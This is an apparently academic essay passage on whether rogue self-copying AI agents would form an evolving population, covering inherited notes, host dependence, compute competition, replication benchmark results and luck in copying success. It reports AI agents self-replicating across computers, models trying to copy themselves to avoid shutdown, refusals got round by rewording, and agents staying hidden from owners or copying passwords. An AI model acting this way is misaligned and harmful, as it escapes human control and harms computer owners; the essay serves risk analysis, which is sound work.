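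If the agent duplicates its full running state, the copy has the rule, the condition, the record of the three failures and any half-finished work. It also has the same weights, so it should respond to these much as its parent would have. It inherits the parent's misunderstandings and contradictory notes too, as a Pinot meunier cutting inherits the parent vine's mixture of genetically different cells. The two agents will soon diverge from this shared starting point, since a model's output is partly random and different things will happen on the two machines.

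How a narrow start affects selection is easiest to see when a parent's notes disagree. Suppose an agent has several thousand notes, of which 60 per cent favour keeping spare copies and 40 per cent favour shutting down when the job is done. Score each new copy by the share of its notes that favour spare copies. If every copy gets all the notes, every copy scores 0.6, and the variance among them is zero. If each gets *n* notes picked at random, the variance is

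0.6 × 0.4 / *n*.

When each copy starts from ten notes, the variance between copies is 0.024. When each starts from one note, it is 0.24, ten times as much, because each copy then scores either 1 or 0. If a copy that started from one note writes later notes that all express the same disposition, its own copies will have that disposition whichever note they receive. Starting from one note has then turned differences among one agent's notes into differences between agents, which selection can act on.

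A real agent probably wouldn't pick notes at random. If it always passed on the notes that best served its current goal, its copies would start with few notes, but they would also start alike. A narrow start doesn't help selection unless what gets passed on varies. A fertilised egg is tiny compared with the body, but it carries a full set of genes, and these differ from egg to egg. Of the three, the bare launch passes on the least of the parent's experience, but it gives selection no variation to act on if all the agents have the same weights.

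File size could be a misleading measure of how much a new agent inherits. A megabyte of notes beside a 140-gigabyte weight file makes up less than a thousandth of one per cent of the agent, so a bare launch, from the weights alone, passes on almost everything by size. But if all agents in the population have the same weights, it passes on none of what distinguishes one from another.

Of the three methods, launching weights with a short set of notes gives selection the most to act on, provided the notes vary and copies pass similar notes to their own offspring. The crucial part could be as small as one sentence. Ada's fixed sentence goes into every call to the model, so changing it could affect all of her later behaviour. But Ada doesn't copy herself, and *Measuring What Persists* describes a way to keep a single agent stable.

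### Are weights a germ line?

An agent's weights resemble a germ line in some ways, and its runtime state resembles a soma, or body. In biology, the Weismann barrier keeps changes in the body from reaching the reproductive cells. Ordinary use similarly leaves an agent's weights unchanged. The runtime state supports the agent's work, accumulates errors and usually disappears when the run ends.

*Soma as transmission control in multicellular evolution* (Rivas-Santisteban and Poyatos) discusses the "dirty work" hypothesis about why bodies evolved, which holds that body cells take on jobs that tend to cause mutations and so shield the cells that reproduce. This explanation fits the comparison with agents rather well. A working agent reads web pages and messages from strangers, any of which might mislead it or plant a false instruction in its notes. Restarting from the weights discards whatever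 the agent has absorbed.

The comparison fails once agents pass notes to their copies. Rivas-Santisteban and Poyatos define the germ line by what reaches later generations, not by cell type or position in the body. If a piece of ordinary fungal tissue breaks off and grows into a new fungus, that piece was germ line. By the same test, a note belongs to an agent's germ line if it is passed to a copy, and to its soma otherwise. Applying the definition to notes stretches it, because they apply it only to genetic material and exclude bodily signals that influence offspring without adding to their genes. But what a copy received is the right basis for drawing the distinction in agents too.

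Whether an agent's notes count as soma or germ line may also change with circumstances. Myxobacteria are soil bacteria whose cells can all reproduce while food is plentiful. When they starve, they gather into a mound in which about 100,000 cells become spores and most of the others die. An agent might similarly treat most of its notes as soma in normal times and throw them away, but save them all as germ line when its host is about to shut down.

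Agents that edit the notes they pass on depart further from biology. An animal that learns to avoid a poison can't pass that lesson on through its eggs, but the website agent can write its rule about spare copies into the file its next copy will read. What happens to the parent can therefore directly change what the offspring inherits, and the offspring can edit the file again before passing it on. Selection can still act on differences between the notes, but the agents' editing may change them far more than selection does.

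If the website agent fine-tuned its model on records of its own work, the habit of keeping spare copies could also get into the weights. Deleting the notes would then not remove the habit, and even a copy started from the weights alone would inherit it.

In some designs, the notes persist while the weights can be replaced. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) describes agents whose identity, memory and code are stored outside the model, so they can move to a different model or server and carry on. Ada's files would also work with another company's model. The new model may interpret the same notes differently, but a goal written in them could outlast every set of weights used to pursue it.

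Integration is hard to score in designs that allow such swaps. Weights, software and notes depend on each other completely while the agent runs, since none of them does anything alone. Yet each can be moved to a different agent and work just as well there, whereas moving a liver to another body takes surgery. A set of notes might spread through many models while the weights it started with died out. Selection would then be acting on the notes and the weights separately, and less on the agent as a whole.

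Germ–soma separation is easier to find in a team of processes. Suppose one coordinating process, like a queen bee, handles reproduction because it holds the only credentials for renting new machines, while its helpers do the rest of the work. A helper strongly inclined to copy itself could not do so, and its private notes would vanish with the team unless the coordinator kept them. If every process had the credentials, the team would be more like an oak, whose branches all make acorns. A helper that spent its time launching copies of itself could then found its own lineage, even if that harmed the team's work. Replication-seeking goals could therefore spread from inside a team whose original goal had nothing to do with replication.

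### A thousand offspring or one large agent

All of this assumes that a copy is a new individual, but it may just be more of the old one, like a new trunk in an aspen grove. An oak's branches are connected by a trunk and an aspen grove's trunks by underground roots, and this difference in shape hardly seems a reason to count the oak as one tree and the grove as hundreds. Violets grow in the same way, though the runners they spread by break easily, so if an aspen grove is one individual, a patch of violets seems to be one too. Janzen counted dandelions this way. He did the same for aphids, which produce young from unfertilised eggs for part of their life cycle, because the offspring have the same genes as their mother.

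Under Janzen's rule, a thousand agents with identical weights are one agent, at least if weights play the part of genes. The rule is in one way easier to apply to software than to plants, because two weight files can match exactly. Godfrey-Smith objects that mutations build up inside every large organism, so its cells are never truly identical.

His other objection does carry over. If new individuals had to have new genes, a bacterium that divided without mutating would not have reproduced. If two strains share a dish with a toxin that only one can tolerate, the tolerant strain takes over. This is a clear case of natural selection, but under Janzen's rule there would be only two individuals, one of which had grown. The same problem could arise in a rogue population. If agents with identical weights had different notes, passed them on, and left different numbers of copies because of them,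 selection would be happening within what would count as a single individual under the rule.

Godfrey-Smith uses a bottleneck, a narrowing between generations, to separate reproduction from growth. Dandelions and aphids start each new body from a single cell, so they reproduce. Aspen trunks and strawberry plants start from a bigger piece of the parent, which makes them intermediate cases. By this test, an agent launched from bare weights or a short file would clearly be an offspring. A full duplicate passes through no bottleneck, but neither does a bacterium that splits in two, and bacteria clearly reproduce. The test was meant for things built from smaller reproducers, and a single agent process may not be built that way.

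Brigandt offers a more useful guide, explaining that Godfrey-Smith judges whether a process is growth or reproduction partly by how far it permits evolution by selection. Strawberry plants can evolve if they vary, pass on their differences, and differ in how many new plants they send out, whether we call the runners growth or reproduction. So a thousand instances that read and write one shared file of notes are best seen as one large agent, because any difference that enters the file soon spreads to all of them. A thousand instances with private notes, like the separate agents in *SemaClaw*, are closer to a thousand offspring. Instances with private notes but a shared account are somewhere in between, like aspen trunks, because cancelling the account would stop them all.

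Agents can be counted differently for other purposes. Godfrey-Smith remarks that identical twins deserve two votes, though in another sense they may form a single unit. *How to Count AIs* asks whether seventeen instances of Claude are one agent or seventeen, and proposes looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. This approach may suit a court deciding who is responsible for some harm. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* uses authority as the test. Even if two copies have identical memories, only the authorized successor may resume as the sole continuation of the original. A rogue population has no responsible human to give that authorization, so the test can't be used to identify which member continues an earlier agent.

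An agent may also move without multiplying, by starting up on a new machine and deleting itself from the old one. Godfrey-Smith discusses a similar case in animals, the caterpillar that becomes a butterfly. Most of its cells may die, which is a narrowing, but one caterpillar can produce only one butterfly. If the agents in a population only moved, some could do better than others only by surviving longer, so the population would have to keep shrinking for selection to continue.

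The counting method can even reverse the apparent direction of selection. Suppose agents A and B have the same weights. A's notes recommend running as many processes as possible, so it adds 99 processes that share its notes and sets up one independent copy with its own notes. B's notes recommend independence, so it sets up four such copies. If A's recommendation scores 1 and B's scores 0, the average is 0.5. The last column shows the selection differential, D.

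| What counts as an individual | A's offspring | B's offspring | A's relative fitness | B's relative fitness | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each running process | 100 | 4 | 1.92 | 0.08 | +0.46 |
| Each agent with its own notes | 1 | 4 | 0.40 | 1.60 | −0.30 |
| Each distinct set of weights | 0 | 0 | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |

Selection strongly favours A's notes if we count processes, but it favours B's if we count agents with their own notes. If we use Janzen's rule, A and B are parts of one individual, so there is no selection to measure.

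The middle row is the best guide to which notes will spread, but one generation may be too short to judge. A's hundred processes might later set up independent copies much faster than B's few agents can, just as a big oak drops more acorns than a small one. In that case, A's growth helped it reproduce, and a count taken after several more rounds would show it. If the processes never set up independent copies, they add nothing to A's fitness, and they may all stop when someone cancels their shared account.

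## Copying with borrowed machinery: dependence on hosts and competition for compute

Besides an account that someone else can cancel, a rogue agent would need other people's computers, electricity, network connections and software, and perhaps their money. As viruses show, such dependence does not by itself make a population marginal. What the agents borrow matters more, as does whether the owners have any say in which agents get copied.

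### Simple, collective and scaffolded reproducers

Godfrey-Smith sorts reproducers by where their copying machinery is. A simple reproducer, such as a bacterium, needs food and a tolerable temperature, but it contains the molecules that copy its DNA and build new cell parts. A collective reproducer, such as an animal, consists of simple reproducers or smaller collectives. A scaffolded reproducer depends entirely on machinery outside itself. Viruses are scaffolded, and so are genes, because a stretch of DNA cannot copy itself without a cell around it.

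The boundaries are not sharp. *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents*, an essay that extends the scheme to goals, treats the bacterium as the standard simple reproducer and cells like ours as less clear cases. Our cells contain mitochondria, which release energy from food and descend from free-living bacteria. Mitochondria still multiply on their own schedule but have lost most of their genes to the cell nucleus. *Reproduction, symbiosis, and the eukaryotic cell* (Godfrey-Smith, 2015) analyses the origin of such cells as a series of transitions.

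AI agents don't fit neatly into one category either, because they do only part of their own copying. Unlike a virus particle, an agent that copies itself to another computer decides which files to send and where, and checks that the copy works. But the two computers' operating systems move the files, and the new host's chips run the copy.

| Case | What it brings | What it borrows |
|---|---|---|
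| Bacterium | Its genes and the machinery that copies them | Food, space and tolerable conditions |
| Agent with its own weights | The model, the software around it and a plan for copying both | A computer, its operating system, electricity and a network |
| Agent that calls a company's model | Software, notes and instructions | All of that, plus the model |
| HIV | Its genes and a few enzymes | Nearly everything that builds a new virus |
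| A note that agents pass on | Text | Everything else |

An agent with its own weights depends on outside machinery to carry out the copying, as a scaffolded reproducer does, but it controls the copying more like a simple reproducer. An agent that calls a company's model is more like a virus, because it can't plan a copy if the company cuts off its access.

Hintze answers the objection that nothing so dependent on a host could really evolve by pointing out that no known organism is strictly self-sustaining. Humans need a mate, amino acids that their bodies can't make, and the right surroundings. Even the self-copying patterns that mathematicians study rely on the rules of their grid. But this answer doesn't distinguish a lack of resources from a lack of machinery. A starving bacterium will divide again when food arrives, whereas a virus outside a cell can't be copied, however much raw material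 is available.

Natural selection can improve the enzymes bacteria use for copying, because the enzymes are part of what bacteria inherit, but it can't give a rogue population of AI agents faster chips, because the chips don't descend from earlier chips in the population. Selection can only favour agents that make better use of the chips they find.

### Why viruses still evolve well

*Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* describes how retroviruses, such as HIV, reproduce. The virus's genes are RNA. After infection, a DNA version of them becomes part of the cell's genome. The cell later copies that DNA back into RNA and makes proteins for the coats of new viruses. A new virus particle need not contain any matter from its parent, but the parent's structure determines the new particle's structure, and small variations are passed on reliably.

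This works because the cell's machinery will copy almost any version of the virus that reaches it. A mutant that enters cells more easily, or that a drug no longer stops, is copied by the same process as its rivals, so it leaves more offspring because of its own genes. HIV also brings the enzyme that turns its RNA into DNA, and that enzyme's frequent mistakes supply much of the variation.

Computers, too, copy data regardless of its content, whether it is an agent's notes or a holiday photograph. But they copy too accurately to supply variation as HIV's enzyme does, and they have owners who care what is copied.

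### What hosts select for

A reader of Boudry's essay observed that every processor has an owner who wants it for their own purposes, so a feral AI would constantly have to fight computer security. Boudry agreed and expected a permanent arms race that neither side wins. The owner decides which programs run, how much of the machine each one gets and when to wipe the disk. In these respects an owner resembles an immune system more than a cell's copying machinery.

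Another reader told Boudry that viruses tend to become milder in a species they have long infected, since a dead host can't spread them, and predicted that selection would likewise make AIs that depend on people less harmful. Boudry agreed that natural selection "cares" only about transmission. But harm can help transmission, as when cholera spreads through the diarrhoea that kills its victims. An office will probably soon remove an agent that badly slows its computers, but one that quietly copies the customers' passwords may stay for years. Computer owners therefore select against agents they notice, and may miss harmful ones.

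Being useful can also help an agent last. Suppose the website agent has copied itself to a stranger's server and, to keep its website running, repairs faults in the server's other software. If the stranger never inspects the server because everything works, the agent can keep running for longer. If he finds the agent and decides to keep it, he has authorized it, and it is becoming domesticated rather than rogue.

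None of this requires a goal of replicating. An agent that copies itself only when its server is failing may outlast one that copies itself every hour, because each copy is a chance for someone to notice. But a capable agent that wanted to spread could also copy itself rarely to avoid being noticed. Infrequent copying among the surviving agents would therefore be weak evidence about whether they want to spread.

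Hosts can also change what selection acts on. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* describes "ecological scaffolding", in which the environment imposes Darwinian properties on groups that lack them. Resources that occur in scattered patches can do this to cells, and computers are also patches. If an owner who finds one agent wipes the whole machine, all the agents on it are lost together. Groups whose members copied themselves sparingly would then last longer and have more time to start groups elsewhere. Within a group, though, an agent that copied itself freely would still leave more copies than its neighbours.

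### Fixed and expanding supplies of compute

Reproductive competition (α) depends on how much compute, or processing power, is available. Suppose lineages A and B each start with 100 agents, and each week A multiplies by 1.2 and B by 1.1. In one case there is enough compute for every agent. In the other there is only enough for 200, so each week agents disappear at random until 200 are left.

| | A, unlimited room | B, unlimited room | A, 200 places | B, 200 places |
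|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After 10 weeks | 619 | 259 | 141 | 59 |
| After 50 weeks | about 910,000 | about 11,700 | 197 | 3 |

A's share rises equally fast in both cases, to about 70 per cent after 10 weeks and 99 per cent after 50. But B grows more than a hundredfold when there is room and nearly disappears when there isn't. If B's agents are trying to keep a website online, far more agents pursue that goal than at the start when there is room, even though they make up only one agent in a hundred.

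Scarcity also changes which traits help. An agent gains a lot by pushing a rival off a computer when every computer is taken, but little when an empty one is available. Selection for attacking other agents, or for defending a machine against them, therefore needs a high α.

The advantage can even switch from one type of agent to another as computers fill up. Let *b* be the number of copies an agent makes per day when every suitable computer is free, *f* the fraction that are still free and *d* the rate at which owners remove agents. A lineage then grows at the daily rate

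*bf* − *d*.

Suppose loud agents make four copies a day but last only two days on average, so their daily death rate, *d*, is 0.5. Quiet agents make one copy a day and last twenty days on average, so their *d* is 0.05. When every computer is free, the loud lineage grows at a rate of 3.5 per day and the quiet one at 0.95, so the loud agents soon outnumber the quiet ones. But the loud agents can't replace their losses once the fraction of computers that are free, *f*, falls below 0.5/4, or 12.5 per cent. The quiet agents keep growing until *f* falls to 5 per cent. By then the loud lineage is shrinking, and it eventually dies out.

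The numbers are invented, but models of competing virus strains work much the same way. Someone reasoning from the early growth of a rogue population would predict agents that copy themselves readily, while someone reasoning from its crowded later state would predict agents that are good at staying on the machines they already occupy.

In practice, the supply of compute would be limited but could grow. Agents that rented computers would compete with every other customer, but the rental companies could buy more machines. Competition would also be stronger between some agents than others. Two agents drawing on one account compete for its balance even when computers are plentiful, while agents with separate accounts on different continents might hardly affect each other. In Hintze's population experiment, α was high by design because each generation had exactly 100 places.

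### What makes scattered agents one population

Counting all the agents in the world that run without authorization as one population may mean little. *The relativity of Darwinian populations and the ecology of endosymbiosis* requires the members of an evolving population to be causally connected. Suppose two groups of agents are on separate networks, and the owner of one network doubles its number of computers. The agents there may double too. If someone counts both groups as one population, selection will seem to have favoured whatever traits the group that grew had, although neither group took anything from the other.

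*Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* argues that reproductive competition is the core of what binds a paradigm population together but is not enough, since foxes and hawks may compete for the same rabbits without forming one population. Matthewson therefore adds elements of the biologist Alan Templeton's notion of exchangeability. Organisms are ecologically exchangeable if they have the same requirements and tolerances, so that any of them could take another's place.

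AI agents could compete without being exchangeable. A model with 122 billion weights may need two high-end chips, while a model with 27 billion needs only one. The smaller model could then take over any machine that the larger one loses, but the larger model could not always take over the smaller one's machines. Agents that call a company's model need no such chips, and might compete with the other two mainly for money. On Matthewson's account, these may be three interacting populations, like foxes, hawks and rabbits, and researchers would have to measure selection within each one.

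### Tests of whether agents can copy themselves

Researchers initially tested only whether an agent could copy its files. Pan and colleagues showed in 2024 that it could, as Hintze notes. In the same group's 2025 test, a model with 32 billion weights succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts when it had direct access to the target computer.

RepliBench, which Black and colleagues published in 2025, splits self-copying into parts. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), it has 86 tasks in 20 families, which cover obtaining resources, getting the model's weights, setting them up on a new computer and staying there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored over 50 per cent on 15 of the families when it had ten tries at each task and needed only one success. If the tries were independent, a success rate of 7 per cent per try would be enough for such a score. RepliBench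 also tested the parts separately, and an agent that sometimes succeeds at each part may rarely complete them all in a row.

The UK government's AI Security Institute reported that the success rate on its replication tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. It saw no agent attempt to replicate spontaneously.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports the most complete test so far. Agents were told to break into a second computer and set up a working copy of a model there, along with the software and instructions to run it as an agent. An attempt counted as a success if the copy answered requests. The Qwen models, whose weights are public, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models couldn't reach their own weights, so they copied Qwen's.

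| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Successes out of all runs | Success rate when it didn't refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 43 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 40 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 50 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 127 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 82 | 33% |
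| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 124 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 of 26 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 59 | 33% |

The 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 is the rate at which it copied Qwen's weights, not a rate of self-replication. Claude was the copying machinery, much as a cell is for a virus. The Qwen rows are better evidence about reproduction.

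Some copies made further copies. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread through four computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. Each agent passed that instruction on word for word. Heredity was therefore very high, but the researchers had written the inherited instruction, which told the agents to copy themselves.

Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62 per cent of its first-stage runs, but Air and colleagues could get round refusals by rewording the task. If the agents in a rogue population inherited different wordings, selection would favour wordings that the model did not refuse. The population would become better at copying itself without any change in its weights or its task.

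Other tests measure whether agents copy themselves without being told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses two situations, one in which an agent must keep a service running as demand changes, and another in which an automatic process keeps shutting services down to free up resources. Zhang, Yu, Guo and Shao (2025), cited by Air and colleagues, found that over half the models they tested tried to copy themselves under similar pressures. These attempts may be another case of instrumental convergence.

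### Whether a rogue population exists

None of these tests demonstrated a self-sustaining rogue population. Air and colleagues made the computers vulnerable on purpose, left out defences that real systems would have, gave the agents each target's address and stopped the longest chain after three copies. They think the hardest step in the real world would be finding vulnerable computers with suitable chips, a step they didn't test.

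A population can sustain itself only if each agent makes, on average, at least one lasting copy before the owner of its host removes it. Air and colleagues say each copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, and cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder. An agent that tried once an hour for 10 days would make 240 attempts, and at a success rate of 6 per cent it would leave about 14 copies. But if it needed 20 days to find each suitable computer, it would leave at most half a copy on average, and the population would die out. Whether a population persists therefore depends much more on the supply of vulnerable hosts than on the success rates measured so far.

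Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies by how well they measure what they claim to and how far their results apply outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they found on it support opposite conclusions. Their review covers only models available up to mid-2025, which excludes most of the models that Air and colleagues tested. The rating may never rise much, since the most realistic test would be to release a self-copying agent, which no responsible researcher would do.

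The lack of reported cases is only moderate evidence that there are none. Uuk and colleagues warn that the most severe incidents might escape detection. Hintze thinks a current large model could not spread covertly because it needs so much computing power. Air and colleagues dispute this kind of argument. They say that large file transfers and busy chips are routine at companies that run AI models, and that Qwen3.6-27B needs only one data-centre chip. Hintze's point is stronger for the largest models, which are also best able to copy themselves.

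### The comparison with computer worms

Boudry calls computer viruses and worms a natural experiment in rogue self-copying software, one that has been running since the 1980s with billions of machines to infect. Boudry points out that they have not taken over the internet or brought down civilisation.

Worms can spread widely without evolving. The Slammer worm of 2003 reached most of the vulnerable computers on the internet in about ten minutes, and every copy was the same few hundred bytes. It copied itself accurately and often, but there was no variation for selection to act on. Boudry describes worms as "constantly mutating", which is hard to reconcile with his and Friederich's view that most computer viruses have no source of new variants. Some malicious programs scramble their code with each copy to avoid detection, but this usually doesn't change what the program does, so improvements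 don't build up. New abilities come mainly from programmers who write and release better versions.

Language models have made another kind of worm possible. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Cohen and colleagues in which a piece of text spread between AI applications that read it and passed it on. The text had no model of its own and, like a virus, depended entirely on its hosts.

Traditional worms have been held back by their need for a programmer to add each method of attack. A self-copying agent could get past that limit. In the four-computer chain, each copy faced a different weakness and worked out how to exploit it. That flexibility came from the weights, which never changed, so it wasn't evolution. The agents could evolve if they recorded what worked and their copies inherited the notes. Boudry's natural experiment is therefore good evidence that defenders can live with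 software that spreads, but the evidence is weaker for software that can also pass on what it learns.

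## Luck and intrinsic traits in copying success

A rogue agent may leave many copies because it is good at copying itself, or because the first computer it reached was badly defended. Godfrey-Smith's dependence on intrinsic character (S) is high when well-designed agents usually leave more copies than badly designed ones, and low when luck largely determines which agents leave more. Notes about what works help an agent's copies only if success depends on what agents know and not mainly on where they happen to be.

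### Lightning and genetic drift

The lightning example is a variant of a story that the philosopher Michael Scriven told in 1959 about identical twins, one of whom dies when a bomb explodes or a tree falls. Sober (2019) explains in *Fitness and the Twins* that philosophers usually conclude that fitness can't be the same thing as the number of offspring an individual actually has, because the twins were equally able and one was just luckier.

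When luck of this kind changes how common different variants are, biologists call the change genetic drift. Brigandt explains that Godfrey-Smith rejects the common view among biologists that drift and selection are two separate forces acting on a population. In Godfrey-Smith's view, what people call drift is largely what happens in populations that score low on both S and continuity (C), where circumstances matter a lot and tiny differences have large effects.

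Bourrat (2016), in *Explaining Drift from a Deterministic Setting*, uses Godfrey-Smith's idea to explain why drift weakens as populations grow. The same explanation applies to agents. Suppose two kinds of agent are equally good at copying themselves, and some computers are easier to break into than others. With five agents of each kind, one kind will probably reach more of the easy computers and become more common than the other. With five million of each, both kinds will reach almost the same mixture of computers, so neither will gain much on the other. This doesn't require true randomness, only that the agents' own traits don't determine which computers they reach.

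Drift can be strong even in a large population if very few places can support offspring. Bourrat's example is dandelion seeds blowing over bare rock. Suppose the seeds are of two equally common types, and only two patches can support a plant, with room for one each. Half the time, the same type takes both patches and the other disappears, however many seeds there were. For such cases, biologists estimate an effective population size, which is roughly the number of individuals that contribute to the next generation. A thousand rogue agents competing for the only two unguarded computers with suitable chips would drift much like a population of two.

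The selection term in the Price equation includes differences in copying success that come from luck as well as from ability. If agents with a certain goal happen to land on computers where copying is easy, the covariance between that goal and the number of copies is positive, even though the goal didn't help them copy themselves.

### Which properties belong to the agent

Godfrey-Smith counts a property as intrinsic if it doesn't depend on the existence and arrangement of other things. Having mitochondria is intrinsic to an organism, while being in a particular place or being someone's sister is not. An agent's weights, and the notes and instructions stored with them, are intrinsic by this test, but the host it runs on is extrinsic. But if some agents reach better hosts because they have notes on where to look, the difference in hosts comes from a difference between the agents, and it is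 fair to credit the agents with the result.

Credentials are harder to classify. An access key is stored in the agent's files, so having it is intrinsic, but whether it opens an account with money in it depends on a company's records. That dependence alone doesn't rule out credentials as intrinsic traits, since a gene for digesting milk is also useless where there is no milk. A better reason to treat credentials separately is that all copies of a key share one balance, while copies of a gene can each work in a different body. This makes an account more like a territory than a trait. Selection can leave the population with the agents that hold good accounts, but it can then change little else, as with the possums that came to live in the good areas.

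Whether credentials count as part of the agent affects what one would predict. Suppose two groups of agents have different goals, and one group happens to have a well-funded account. If credentials count, S is high, and selection may appear to have favoured that group's goal. If they don't, S is low, and the goal spread because the group happened to have money. The goal becomes common either way, but on the second view its advantage should vanish when someone closes the account.

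Bourrat attributes a difference in number of offspring to selection only if it results from a difference in traits that are intrinsic and stay the same across the relevant range of circumstances, such as having a particular gene. In one of his examples, two animals are equally susceptible to a disease, but only one catches it. That animal burns fat fighting the disease and has a different number of offspring as a result. Its amount of fat is intrinsic, but the difference in offspring was a matter of luck, so he does not attribute it to selection.

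Agents' notes often fail this stricter test. An agent that finds a list of passwords on its host and writes them down has been lucky. But it can pass the list on to its copies, whereas an animal that loses fat doesn't pass on the loss. The copies have the passwords on any host they reach, so a note the parent got by luck can be a stable trait in its offspring. Bourrat's account allows for this, because he says that what counts as invariable depends on the conditions and the period of time. If some models habitually search every host for passwords while others never do, that habit is also a stable difference between them.

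Luck can also favour the same type repeatedly. Bourrat imagines two equally fit types of dandelion, one of which grows nearer a river, where most of the good patches are. Its seeds keep landing in good places, so it spreads predictably, although the plants' own traits don't explain why. He calls this a correlated response and distinguishes it from both selection and random drift. A rogue population could show the same pattern if one company's agents escaped into a network full of powerful machines and another's escaped into a small office. Finding out whether the agents' traits mattered would require running each kind of agent on the other's hosts.

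That comparison requires deciding when two hosts count as the same environment. Sober argues that there is no uniquely correct answer even for the twins, since they were in slightly different places when the lightning struck. He thinks evolutionary biology doesn't need one, because it studies the fitness of traits, averaged over many individuals. An organism lives only once, so estimating its fitness is like estimating a coin's bias from one toss. He grants that cloning the organism many times and raising the clones in identical environments could give a reasonable estimate, though this would also require cloning all the organisms it interacts with.

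Software is easy to clone, and repeated tests, like those Air and colleagues ran, measure an agent's ability much better than the history of a single escaped agent could. The environment is still a problem, because a rogue agent's fitness depends on the computers it would find, not on the ones researchers built for the test.

### Copies that start out identical

If two agents have the same weights, instructions and notes, only their circumstances can make one leave more copies than the other. They may be on different hosts or receive different messages. The randomness in a model's output is also a circumstance, because it comes from random numbers that software generates on the host. Two identical agents on identical hosts might therefore guess different passwords, only one of which is correct. With the same random numbers and the same input, they should make the same guess.

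As long as all the agents in a rogue population are exact copies, every difference in their success is due to luck. One agent might leave a million descendants and the rest none, but nothing about that agent would explain why. Once the agents' notes begin to differ, luck is no longer the only cause, but the differences in their notes may still have only a small effect on success.

### How much of the variance is luck

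Snyder and Ellner, in *Pluck or luck*, measure the contribution of luck with a standard formula from probability theory:

Var(R) = E[Var(R | x)] + Var(E[R | x]).

For agents, R is the number of copies an agent leaves, and x is its variant. The first term is the average variance in R among agents of the same variant, which is luck. The second is the variance between the variants' average values of R.

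Suppose half the agents are variant A, which succeeds on 11 per cent of hosts, and half are variant B, which succeeds on 10 per cent. Each agent tries one host, and leaves 20 copies if it succeeds and none if it fails. A's agents therefore leave 2.2 copies on average, and B's leave 2.0. If *p* is the chance of success, the variance within a variant is 20² × *p*(1 − *p*). That is 39.16 for A and 36 for B, which averages 37.58. The two variants' averages are each 0.1 away from the overall average of 2.1, so the variance between them is 0.1², or 0.01. The share due to the difference between variants is

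0.01 / (37.58 + 0.01) ≈ 0.03 per cent.

Luck accounts for the other 99.97 per cent. Learning that a particular agent succeeded therefore raises the probability that it is an A only from 50 per cent to 11/21, or about 52 per cent. Even if A succeeded on half of all hosts, five times as often as B, the difference between the variants would account for only 19 per cent of the variance.

This percentage is a useful guide to S but not identical to it. It also depends on how much the agents vary (V), so it would be zero if every agent were of variant A, however well designed A was. If A's agents also happened to start near better computers, the formula would count that advantage as part of the variant's effect.

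A small difference between averages can still matter, because luck tends to even out over many agents. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. With *n* agents of each kind, the standard error of the difference between A's and B's averages is

√((39.16 + 36) / *n*).

A's expected lead is 0.2. The standard error is still that large when *n* is about 1,900, so even then the lead would be no bigger than the typical effect of chance. The table shows how often each variant would leave more copies in a single generation.

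| Agents of each kind | A leaves more | B leaves more | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 32% | 30% |
| 100 | 55% | 36% | 9% |
| 1,900 | 84% | 15% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 1% | Less than 1% |

With ten agents of each kind, the worse variant, B, leaves more copies almost as often as the better one, A, but with 10,000 of each, A nearly always leaves more. A multiplies 1.1 times as fast as B each generation, so in a large population it would grow from half of all agents to about 90 per cent in 23 generations.

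Low S therefore weakens a selection argument without refuting it. Predicting which goal will become common then requires a larger population or more generations. It also requires an advantage that stays with the same variant. If A did better only on computers that owners later repaired, it would not grow steadily for 23 generations.

The figure of 1,900 assumes that agents succeed or fail independently. If they worked in groups of ten that shared an account and always succeeded or failed together, it would take about 1,900 groups of each kind, or 19,000 agents. Rare but huge successes would increase the number even more. Suppose success were 100 times rarer for both variants but produced 2,000 copies instead of 20, perhaps because most agents failed and a few broke into data centres. The averages would still be 2.2 and 2.0, but it would take about 210,000 agents of each kind for the expected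 difference to equal one standard error.

### Luck in undoubted Darwinian populations

Luck also dominates in some populations that are clearly Darwinian. Snyder and Ellner studied the black-legged kittiwake, a long-lived gull. Some kittiwakes survive and breed better than others, and Snyder and Ellner assumed that the best survivors were also the best breeders, which makes traits as important as possible. Even so, differences in quality explained only 38.9 per cent of the variance in the number of offspring a bird had in its lifetime, and 33.7 per cent of the variance in lifespan. Much of the rest arose because adults of the same quality die at very different ages.

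Snyder and Ellner also examined two plants from Idaho's sagebrush country, a shrub (*Artemisia*) and a grass (*Pseudoroegneria spicata*). Crowding in the first year explained only 0.3 per cent of the variation in lifetime reproduction in the shrub and 0.5 per cent in the grass. They had expected it to explain a lot, because seedlings crowded by larger neighbours are much more likely to die. Size at age two explained another 1.0 and 1.4 per cent. About 86 per cent of the variation in each species came from events after age two that were unrelated to early crowding or size.

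Since crowding depends on where a seed lands, the plant figures don't measure S. They show that a factor can strongly affect an individual's survival and still explain almost none of the variation in lifetime success. "Luck" in these models is the variation that the chosen factors leave unexplained, so it may include the effects of unmeasured traits.

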